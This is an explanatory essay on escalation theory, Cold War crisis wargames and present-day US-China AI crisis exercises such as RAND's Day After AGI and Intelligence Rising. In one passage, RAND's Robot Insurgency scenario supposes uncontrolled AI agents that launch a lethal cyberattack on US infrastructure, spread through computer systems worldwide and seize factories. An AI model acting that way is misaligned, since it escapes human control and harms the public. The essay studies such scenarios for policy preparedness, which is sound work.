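# Escalation and De-escalation Moves in Simulated Great-Power AI Crises

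## What a simulated AI crisis is and what counts as escalation

A simulated AI crisis is a game in which people play governments, usually those of the United States and China, in a confrontation over advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, think tanks and governments run these games because there is no real case to study. Most are tabletop exercises, in which the players discuss a scenario and decide how to respond. A facilitator runs the game and decides what happens as a result of their moves.

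The powers in these scenarios usually compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) let each contributor define the term in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of work, and with some autonomy. Exercises also set different thresholds, so two games about "AGI" can involve rather different systems.

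A government might care which state obtains AGI first because it fears a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain, real or believed, that goes to the first state to get it. The gain might be a weapon that nobody else can match, or economic growth fast enough to tip the balance of power. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, doubts that either would matter as much as people fear. He argues that because of nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion no longer depends on its wealth. North Korea has a minuscule economy and 2 percent of China's population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure. To overcome such forces, a state with AGI would have to destroy or block practically all of a rival's warheads, using a plan that it could never test and that the rival would have many ways to spoil.

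Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume emphasizes what leaders believe. A disarming first strike may be technically impossible, but a government that thinks its rival is close to being able to launch one could still attack to prevent it. Mueller's point is the more useful of the two for understanding a game, because players act on their briefing and their fears and can't check what AGI would deliver.

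### One turn of a game

In an invented example of a turn, the facilitator opens with a briefing set in 2029. The American team is told that an American company has trained a model that does nearly all the work of the company's research staff. The Chinese team is told only that the company has stopped publishing and that its three largest data centers are drawing far more power than they did a year earlier.

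The American team has half an hour. Its defense secretary worries about theft and sabotage, and the team decides to station air-defense batteries around the data centers and put military cyber units on alert. Someone suggests calling Beijing, but the player acting as president refuses because a call would confirm the breakthrough.

The facilitator then rules that the batteries arrive within two days and that commercial satellites photograph them. The Chinese team sees the photographs but gets no explanation. One of its players argues that a state guards a building like that when it expects an attack, and that it would expect one if it were about to do something that would provoke it. China disperses its mobile missiles. The facilitator tells the American team, and both teams begin the next turn more frightened, though neither has threatened anybody.

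Depending on the design, teams in a simulated crisis move in turn or all at once, and write their own orders or choose from a list. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human participants with AI language models. Eight AI-run nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model acted as facilitator and summarized the consequences. The program then revealed all actions and consequences at the same time and added them to the next day's instructions. This cycle ran for fourteen simulated days.

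Whether or not a simulation has human players, someone other than the players decides what a move leads to. So when an offer calms a simulated crisis, this may be partly because of the facilitator's ruling rather than the rival team's response.

### Escalation, thresholds and Kahn's ladder

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold that matters to at least one of the parties. A threshold is a recognized line, such as the first deaths or the first nuclear use, whose crossing changes what both sides expect. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, in which any increase in violence is escalation. The study began after a general sponsored a game in which the conflict ran out of control, surprising both players and controllers. The same thing had happened in at least one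 earlier Air Force game of those years.

Whether an act counts as escalation depends on more than the damage it does. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed more people and destroyed more than the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima, yet American and Japanese leaders both saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. In the same war, American submarines crippled Japan's economy by sinking its merchant ships, but no single sinking changed the terms of the conflict. A conflict can also escalate without heavier weapons, by spreading to new places or taking on larger aims. For example, a dispute over data centers that moves to the waters around Taiwan has escalated even if nobody there fires a weapon.

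Escalation thresholds exist in people's minds, and this causes most of the trouble. Both sides see some thresholds in much the same way, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Other thresholds matter greatly to one side without the other being aware of them. Washington treats a declaration of independence by Taiwan as an important threshold because it knows how Beijing would react, but a government has no such warning about a sensitivity its rival has not made known. Some thresholds do not exist until somebody reaches them. RAND points out, for example, that American analysts could not predict with certainty how their own government would respond to the destruction of its satellites. Thresholds involving AI are probably often of this kind. It is far from obvious whether stealing a trained model, or cutting the power to the building that houses it, would count as an act of war, and the governments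 concerned may not know either.

Definitions of escalation differ slightly on who must see a threshold as crossed. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague think tank HCSS, requires at least one other state to see the behavior as crossing a threshold. Suppose a team secretly sabotages its rival's AI project and the rival blames a software bug. If the saboteurs think they have crossed a serious line, the sabotage is escalation under RAND's definition but not under HCSS's, at least until another state finds out.

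The best-known model of escalation is the 44-rung ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder crosses six thresholds, from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to a "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. More than half the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons, but the lower rungs are more useful for AI games. The magazine Prospect describes the first three as "subcrisis" maneuvers, such as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. Traditional crises begin above the "Don't Rock the Boat" threshold and run from a confrontation of wills at rung four to dramatic military confrontations at rung nine. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 peaked at about rung nine, according to The New York Review of Books.

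In excerpts collected by the think tank Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the escalation ladder a "methodological device", a convenient list of options, and stresses that none of the paths from a small crisis to all-out war is inevitable. *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War*, a later RAND report, acknowledges that he hedged the idea carefully but criticizes strategists for using the ladder to make policy as though states knew each other's thresholds and those thresholds did not change.

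The ladder's main weakness is that the two sides may not see the same rungs. *Dangerous Thresholds* finds no general answer to whether bombing a city with ordinary explosives is a higher step than using poison gas on soldiers. AI moves are no easier to rank. An American team may place a ban on chip exports low, among the routine economic measures, while the Chinese team places it near the top because it threatens China's whole position. RAND also objects that climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas states often escalate without meaning to and find it harder to de-escalate. The study prefers to compare escalation to crossing the face of a steep ravine, with total war at the bottom.

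### Intent, reception and effect

Judging a move therefore requires separating the player's intent, the rival's interpretation, and the effect on the crisis. In the invented turn, the American team intended the batteries as protection, but the Chinese team saw them as preparation. As a result, missiles left their bases. Anyone who scored the move by its intent would classify it as defensive and miss the escalation.

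RAND calls escalation inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but crosses a line that it does not see or does not think important. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, for example, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defense target for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not yet faced cruise missiles in that conflict, concluded that NATO had sharply escalated the war. Escalation is deliberate when the state knows it is crossing a line, and accidental when, for example, a pilot bombs the wrong target or a unit strays over a border.

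One of the study's most significant examples is the Korean War. As United Nations forces drove north in late 1950, their side considered and dismissed the possibility that China might intervene. China sent in its army, and two more years of fighting followed. Threats do little to prevent mistakes like this one, because a state that does not know it is escalating has made no choice that a threat could change. It lacks information about which actions the other side will not tolerate.

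De-escalation can mean any move that lowers the intensity of a conflict or the chance that it grows, or it can mean the lowering itself. A team may offer restraint and get nothing back. In passages that the Hudson Institute quotes, Kahn observed that one aggressive party is enough to start a quarrel but that an agreement usually takes two. He also warned that de-escalation need not be friendly. After the fall of France in 1940, Hitler avoided provoking the British because he hoped they would lose the will to keep fighting.

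### Cheap talk and costly signals

A call from the American president in the invented turn, telling Beijing that the batteries were defensive, might not have prevented a misreading, because a president planning an attack would say the same thing. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) builds a general argument on this problem. States have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and they have reasons to misrepresent it. They may exaggerate their resolve to get a better deal, or hide a capability to keep the advantage of surprise. Statements that carry no penalty, whether true or false, are called cheap talk, and in Fearon's model a rational listener learns nothing from them.

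He illustrates it with the July 1914 crisis. On July 21, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written that there was bound to be some blustering in St. Petersburg.

A costly signal is an action that shows a state's intent because a state that was bluffing would be unwilling to take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A government *sinks costs* when it uses resources up front that it cannot recover however the crisis turns out, for instance by mobilizing troops. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it is challenged and backs down, as when a president makes a public vow that voters would punish her for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders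 do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

Real signals rarely fit only one type. Mobilization, for example, costs money and also makes backing down more damaging. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types. Installment costs are future expenses that a state must pay whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid now, but the state can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when costs were low.

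Much of this theory is about threats, but it also applies to reassurance. Letting foreign inspectors into a data center is more convincing than promising to be careful, because it risks giving away secrets and a state that meant to cheat would hate to do it. But a risky signal doesn't necessarily calm a crisis. Mobilization is often convincing because it raises the danger of war, so a team can succeed in showing its resolve and still leave everyone worse off.

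Cheap talk may also be more informative than Fearon's model allows. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, notes that a threatened state can do more than give in or stand firm. It can also look for new allies, build arms or strike first. Once a model includes these responses, cheap talk can change what an adversary believes about intentions. A plausible reading is that hostile words are risky for the speaker, since the listener may act on them. AI crisis games resemble Trager's model more than a simple choice between fighting and yielding, because the teams usually have many possible responses.

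### The security dilemma and the preventive motive

The air-defense batteries also illustrate the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, whether or not it intends harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI makes it worse still. Outsiders can count missiles, but AI progress is hidden in datasets, private code and company computers, and a government that cannot see it will assume the worst. She concludes that a quick and fairly open race to AGI might be safer than a slow and murky one. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks the speed itself is the hazard, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

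But fear alone does not explain a war. Because war is destructive, two frightened states should still prefer some bargain to fighting, and Fearon argues that to explain a war we have to show what stopped them from reaching one. One obstacle is private information, which states cannot credibly share through cheap talk. Another is that a state growing stronger may be unable to commit to honoring a bargain later. This gives its rival a preventive motive, an incentive to attack now because it expects to be weaker later.

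In Fearon's account, a weakening state may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. The rising state would gladly promise to stay moderate to avoid a war while it is still weak, but nothing would force it to keep that promise later. War can therefore break out even when both sides understand each other perfectly. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans. A Russian pledge of restraint would have been so clearly unenforceable that there was little point in proposing one. This problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

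The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state gets there, mainly because of the commitment problem. The parallel is good, but it depends on the trailing state expecting a fall in power that is large compared with the losses from fighting. Fearon's own doubts about AGI and nuclear deterrence concern this condition. In his theory, the rising state can also reduce its rival's fear by limiting or handing over part of the source of its new strength. In an AI crisis, that source would be the model, or the chips and data centers that run it.

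## What Cold War crisis games found about restraint and escalation

American officials played out crises with the Soviet Union and its allies decades before the first AGI scenarios. Their games are useful to compare with the AI exercises because senior people took part in many of them and often explained their decisions afterwards. Their results were mixed. In the Berlin games of the early 1960s, the organizers could hardly get anyone to use a nuclear weapon, while a Pentagon game in 1983 ended with half a billion simulated deaths.

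### RAND's political games

Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described a procedure for studying foreign affairs in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, which RAND's Social Science Division had spent five years developing. They thought the procedure was useful for educating players, finding questions that needed research, and trying out a strategy before it was tested in practice. This last use is close to forecasting, and people later treated some Cold War games as forecasts.

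According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the 1950s, the physical play of these games is essential to understanding their ethics and sets them apart from the computer wargames RAND adopted soon afterwards. The article also notes that many of RAND's researchers had fled the Second World War or lived through its horrors, and that few of them theorized about nuclear war lightly, contrary to their popular image as Dr. Strangeloves. Their thinking still depended on whether they saw such a war as possible, probable or almost inevitable. Someone who is sure that war is coming has less reason to hold back in a crisis.

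### The Berlin crisis games

In 1961 the Soviet Union and the Western powers were confronting each other over Berlin, a divided city deep inside East Germany where American, British and French troops were stationed. The economist Thomas Schelling developed a set of games on the crisis for the White House. He told the broadcaster WGBH that in games of this kind, military officers and civilian officials formed a red team and a blue team, and a control team watched both. The opening story brought the players to a point where they had to do something drastic.

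Schelling at first thought it would be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The organizers of the first crisis game he joined wanted to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, because they believed the war would go nuclear so quickly that events in Europe would matter less. But after many games, he recalled, nothing much had ever happened at the headquarters.

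A typical scenario began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet forces moved in to put it down, then entered Berlin, and the Western garrisons of some 12,000 or 13,000 troops needed rescue or reinforcement. The blue team might send a column down the Autobahn with orders to keep moving, clear any obstacles and return fire, as President Kennedy once did in reality. Schelling described these as games of chicken. Each side tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other, so that the other would back down.

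Schelling gave several reasons why the games stayed below the nuclear threshold. Officials already saw nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons. They also believed strongly that Soviet and American soldiers should never shoot at each other, because that would be war. So the red team preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops. The control team fed both sides false information about each other to provoke more aggressive moves, but this rarely worked. He thought people who reached high office in Washington were cautious even in play and expected similar caution from the Soviets.

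The players came from the American government and occasionally from its allies, so the Soviet restraint in these games was only a Western guess at how the Soviets would behave. Schelling only hoped the games showed that real escalation is hard to start. He was more confident that American officials of the time could not bring themselves to be reckless even in a game.

Two of his smaller observations bear on how states manage thresholds. The first is that sending troops quickly often mattered more than sending many. A platoon that arrived within a day could do what would later take a company, and after three days even a company might be too small. The second came from a game that tested an agreement among the Americans, British, French and Germans on what each would do at stages one, two and three of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the plan had mainly led the allies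 to argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, using the same arguments as before. Governments that agree in advance on how to respond to a dangerous AI system could easily have the same dispute over whether a particular model counts as dangerous.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the defense official John McNaughton, who had taken part in the games, remarked that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019) quotes the remark in *Article Review 120* from later research on the games.

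### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967, the Pentagon ran the SIGMA games, which simulated the Vietnam War while the United States was still deciding how to fight it. Each game took almost a thousand hours of work to design and run. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general (Schneider and Ganz, 2024, *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*).

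Not every SIGMA game had players like these. SIGMA I-64 ran from April 6 to 9, 1964, with three teams of about fifteen players each from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes its adjudication as free, meaning that the control team judged results case by case instead of applying fixed rules. SIGMA II-65 lasted five days in July 1965 and had three moves. Its players ranked from lieutenant colonel to major general, with civilians of similar standing, and the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II-65 Final Report* contrasts it with the cabinet-level exercises usually held three or four times a year.

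In game after game, the American team tried to bomb North Vietnam into submission. It hoped to destroy important targets, break the morale of the communist Viet Cong insurgents in the South, and eventually bring down the government in Hanoi. According to Schneider and Ganz, none of this worked in the games. The director of a 1964 game concluded that North Vietnam could probably withstand any air attacks and commando raids South Vietnam could then carry out, and still keep up its pressure on the South. By 1966, with American troops already fighting in large numbers, the American team and the control team were still arguing about when or how bombing might bring Hanoi to negotiate.

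The red team in the 1962 game had said that it was trying to win, even if that took years, while the American team seemed to be trying not to lose. The bombing was supposed to persuade the opponent that fighting on would bring unacceptable losses, but this opponent had already decided to accept them. The SIGMA I-64 report also said that the proposed strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public, and the controllers of the 1966 game thought the American team was underrating public opinion.

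The games lowered some players' confidence in bombing, as CIA director John McCone and Undersecretary of State George Ball both recorded. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why they were considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent game had shown that such attacks did not work. But LeMay, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called the games useless and biased. One complaint was that they gave airpower too little weight, and McNamara objected that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculation of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a Los Angeles Times article, describes a game played in the late summer of 1964. The United States began sustained bombing within months of that game.

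The forecast was good, but only part of it came from what the American players did. They chose to bomb, which is evidence of how such officials behave. The red team and the controllers decided that the bombing would fail, based on their own judgment of how much punishment North Vietnam could take. LeMay was therefore right to focus his complaint on how the game treated airpower, even though the war went badly for his side of the argument. The problem is harder in AI exercises, because facilitators must decide how a sanction or a cyberattack affects a rival's AI program, and they have no past war to check those decisions against.

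SIGMA also limits how far Schelling's finding applies. Players in his games were restrained about using nuclear weapons and about direct fighting between American and Soviet troops. In SIGMA, officials of the same generation, in the same building, were quite willing to bomb a country that could not retaliate in kind.

### Proud Prophet and the story about Reagan

The best-known nuclear game of the Cold War started on June 13, 1983. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2026), by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, reconstructs it. Schelling had suggested the idea to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and ran the control team. Several hundred people played around the clock for twelve days. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final American decisions through stand-ins because Weinberger worried that his presence would distort the game or that news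 of it would leak to Moscow.

In Jones's account, the game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to trace the attack. Soviet and allied armies then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team responded in kind. The front stabilized, but both sides moved on to larger weapons, striking ports and bridges across Europe and then military targets inside the Soviet Union. Both sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Finally, Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response that NATO's doctrine called for.

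The American team had expected limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviets stop and accept a ceasefire. The red team answered with massive retaliation. Jones concludes that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game doesn't quite establish this, because the red team consisted of American officials and intelligence analysts using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Both teams were American, and they failed to read each other's signals.

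One likely reason this game escalated out of control when the Berlin games had not is that its designers wanted to test existing war plans under stress. The opening included biological and chemical attacks, and the American team then followed NATO's doctrine through its stages, from direct defense to deliberate escalation to general nuclear war. Schelling's players in the 1960s had been free to look for a way out, and they usually did.

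In the popular account, Proud Prophet shocked the Reagan administration out of its nuclear plans. This account comes mainly from the political scientist Paul Bracken, who served as a chronicler of the game and argues that it moderated the administration's thinking and rhetoric. He writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons, irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and threw them out.

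The declassified record neither confirms nor refutes this. The Pentagon has released the after-action report with heavy redactions, including the findings and their "real world implications." The detailed account of the play comes mainly from Bracken's book, a New York Times article, and an interview with Phillip Karber, the analyst who created the game. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* says it is not known whether Weinberger briefed Reagan on the game.

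Proud Prophet is unlikely to have suddenly turned Reagan against nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he had privately disliked them for years, and before he took office his top advisers wondered whether he would order retaliation on warning of a Soviet missile attack. In an address on April 17, 1982, fourteen months before Proud Prophet, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library 1982).

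An effect on the Pentagon is easier to believe. In March 1982 Weinberger had signed planning guidance that embraced the idea of a long nuclear war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, so the game could have changed his mind. But he also insisted on smaller nuclear options, which became available only in the late 1980s. That would be odd if the game had convinced him that limited strikes were hopeless, though he may have wanted an alternative to the huge attacks that were otherwise the only ones ready for immediate use. Other events also encouraged restraint. Washington slowly realized in these years that Moscow feared an American first strike, and after 1985 Reagan had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev.

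Another exercise, Ivy League 82, included a scripted nuclear war that could easily be mistaken for the players' decision. Former Secretary of State William Rogers played the president. On the fourth day, a simulated Soviet attack killed the president, and the vice president ordered full retaliation. But the planners wanted to test procedures, and a Pentagon memo written nearly a year earlier had already outlined a nuclear strike on North America and a simulated American response. The exercise therefore provides no evidence about whether a president would choose nuclear war.

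### Pauly's study of nuclear restraint

For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly collected archival records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, some against nuclear-armed opponents and some not. These records are a better basis for general claims than the memories of designers and players. Earlier surveys had asked ordinary Americans about using nuclear weapons, but the public does not make that decision (Belfer Center, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, a notice for one of Pauly's talks). Pauly therefore looked at whether officials were willing to use the weapons in different scenarios and how they explained their choices in the discussions afterwards.

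He tested five explanations for restraint by looking for each in the players' own words. Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, came up in twelve games. Practicality, the view that nuclear weapons were not militarily useful, came up in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. Only one record mentioned the danger of setting a precedent. Ethics came up in two or three (Ludvik's review gives both figures).

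Ludvik admires the study but doubts that it can separate these causes. Deterrence was the only explanation in five scenarios, and practicality was the only one in SIGMA I-64. The other causes never appeared alone, so they may restrain players only in combination. He also finds roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, for example, participants saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and no one would promise them that using the weapons would not cause escalation. Pauly coded this as deterrence, and Ludvik reasonably thinks it should also be coded as practicality.

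Non-use is informative only if the scenario gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons. Pauly's appendix describes POLEX I simply as a "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops were crushing a Polish revolt and NATO was staying out, as it did in Hungary in 1956, it would be no surprise that the American team didn't use nuclear weapons. DETEX is a better test because its designers deliberately made small nuclear weapons look attractive and low in risk. Even so, the American team never saw how nuclear bombing would deter further attack.

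Scholars disagree most about the players' near silence on ethics. Some argue that a moral taboo explains why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Ludvik thinks that if policymakers held such a taboo, it would appear throughout the records, so he counts its absence as evidence against the theory. This is decent evidence, since the players explained themselves at length and had no obvious reason to hide a moral objection. But people do not always voice the convictions they act on, especially in a Pentagon meeting where practical arguments carry more weight. The title of *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes this possibility.

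Pauly also compared the officials with undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, and found that the officials were much more cautious. This fits Schelling's impression of the people he played with, and it is a reason not to treat students as substitutes for governments.

### What to look for in AI games

If the findings from Cold War games hold in the AI exercises, players will be reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when the facilitator provokes them, and experienced officials will be more reluctant than students. Players will be much more willing to use force below the nuclear threshold, especially against a side that cannot respond in kind. When they use a little force to send a message, the other team will often miss the message and respond to the force. A single strike on a data center, meant as a warning, could easily be misread this way.

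However, one difference could make the comparison with AI crises unreliable. Cold War players knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what nuclear weapons did, and their two most common reasons for restraint, retaliation and lack of military use, both depend on that knowledge. An official who refuses to fire a nuclear shell because it would not stop an invasion has some idea of what the shell would do, while a player deciding whether to let a rival finish training an AGI has only the briefing to go on. That uncertainty might make some players more careful and lead others to assume the worst.

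By the time of the Berlin games, both superpowers also had nuclear arsenals, so neither could stop the other from getting the bomb. In an AI crisis, the capability at stake is often still months or years away, which is when the motive for preventive action is strongest. A closer parallel would be the years before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, though RAND's political games came after that. Fear of retaliation should still deter players in an AI game from using nuclear weapons, because the arsenals still exist, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they will sabotage a rival's data center.

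## The AI crisis exercises compared

Proud Prophet involved several hundred people and lasted twelve days. An AI crisis exercise usually needs about a dozen people and ends within a day, so its organizers can repeat it many times with new players. However, players explore the crisis in less depth in each run, and the record tends to be less detailed.

Three groups regularly run AI crisis exercises, and the biggest difference between the exercises is whether anybody plays China. RAND runs the largest series, Day After AGI. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge built Intelligence Rising, a game about a race between states and technology companies. The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise that starts from its published forecast, *AI 2027*.

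| Exercise | Sponsor | Players | Runs | Who plays China | What decides outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day After AGI | RAND | 10 to 16 people, often as senior US officials | 52 by October 2025, hundreds in all | Nobody | A scenario that RAND writes in advance |
| Intelligence Rising | Its designers, originally at Oxford and Cambridge | Four teams: two states and two technology companies | 43 from September 2020 to July 2024 | One of the four teams | The facilitator, using power scores and dice |
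| AI Futures exercise | AI Futures Project | About a dozen people, one of them as the AI | Known mainly from players' own accounts | One or more players | The facilitator, starting from the pace of progress in *AI 2027* |

### RAND's Day After exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail. The players usually form a Principals Committee, where cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council work out their advice to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action.

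The scenario then jumps forward, usually to a worse situation but sometimes just to an unexpected one, and the group repeats the exercise with the new facts. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. In some sessions, they also consider what the government could have done beforehand. The whole session fits into two hours and requires no preparation from the players.

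RAND kept the format light so that it could run each exercise many times with different kinds of participants. It launched the series because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, and it wants to know what officials would need when one arrives. The RAND researcher Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts then search the notes for the judgments the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they wished somebody had written. The resulting reports are mostly lists of needs. They give much less information about how many groups chose a given move, which one would need to judge whether Americans tend to escalate in a crisis.

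According to Girven, RAND had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about thirteen people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

The scenario closest to a great-power race is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. In Girven's shorter summary, China announces its program. The difference matters because only a public announcement would be a message to Washington.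 In either version, though, the players learn of the program from a briefing and have no Chinese official to question about it.

Robot Insurgency starts with a huge cyberattack by an unknown party on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people die. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories for unknown reasons. RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. China is mainly a suspect in the first turn and a possible partner in the second. Girven also names a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

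Other scenarios have less to do with a rival state. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The phrase "hundreds of games" therefore overstates the evidence about confrontation with China. The published evidence for Two Moonshots comes from six two-hour meetings.

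### Who sat in RAND's meetings

Smith and colleagues break down the players in each run of Robot Insurgency, and the groups were very different. The four runs had 50 players. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of whom had been principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts and only one had worked in government, while all eleven players in the fourth were current or former officials.

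Pauly's comparison of officials with Stanford undergraduates is a reason not to weigh these two runs equally. Junior analysts at a think tank know far more about AI policy than a typical student, but they have not had to live with the consequences of advising a president. If the third and fourth groups recommended different things, experience would be an obvious possible explanation, but the small changes RAND made to the scenario and the list of options between runs could also have contributed.

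The choice of officials also matters. RAND looked first for people whose current or most recent office had a significant role in AI policy, then for people from other national security agencies, and then for people recommended by earlier invitees or its own experts. It deliberately included policymakers without a technical background. But nearly all of these people were interested enough in AI to spend an afternoon on it, while a real Principals Committee would include some who had barely thought about the subject. It's hard to say in which direction this biases the results. Someone who has worried about AGI for years may take a Chinese program more seriously than a busy Treasury secretary would, but also be quicker to see the danger in racing against it.

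RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work from its own income and gifts, including money from philanthropies that also fund AI risk research, such as Open Philanthropy and Longview. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) also reports on three exercises in the same Day After format, held with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these games the governments depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to give them, and international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. An American committee can at least consider ordering a company in its own country to disclose information, so a European exercise is a different test even where the scenario is similar.

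### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, the American team faces opponents who can respond. The game grew out of a free-form role-play that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk first tried in July 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the structured version, which dates from a five-day workshop in 2019.

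Two teams play states, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Google or Baidu. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and how to divide its research effort. Players can try anything they think their government or company could do, in public or in secret. All the teams make their choices without knowing what the others have chosen that turn, and the facilitator then resolves everything together.

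The designers limited teams to two actions per turn because they wanted attention to be scarce, as it is in a real government. The limit can force a team to choose between diplomacy and other measures. A formal offer to Beijing, for example, may take up an action that the American team could have used to protect its laboratories from theft. A real president can telephone Beijing and order better security on the same morning. The simultaneous moves also make some misunderstandings more likely. A team may offer a truce and discover, when the facilitator reads out the results, that its rival launched a cyberattack in the same turn without having heard the offer.

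Teams put research effort into a technology tree, a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. The tree's top level is radically transformative AI, and the race ends when a team deploys it. The facilitator keeps score of each team's budget and three kinds of power. Soft power is roughly influence over others, hard power is the capacity to coerce them, and cyber power covers attack and defense on computer networks. Actions can raise or lower these scores, which affect whether later actions succeed.

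Dice rolls settle much of the remaining uncertainty. If the Chinese team tries to steal an American company's best model, for example, the facilitator considers each side's cyber power and the thieves' plan, and then a roll helps decide whether the theft succeeds. If it fails and the American team never finds out, the crisis stays calm. With a different roll, the same choices might have led to a confrontation. A single game is therefore weak evidence about theft, and it would be better to have many.

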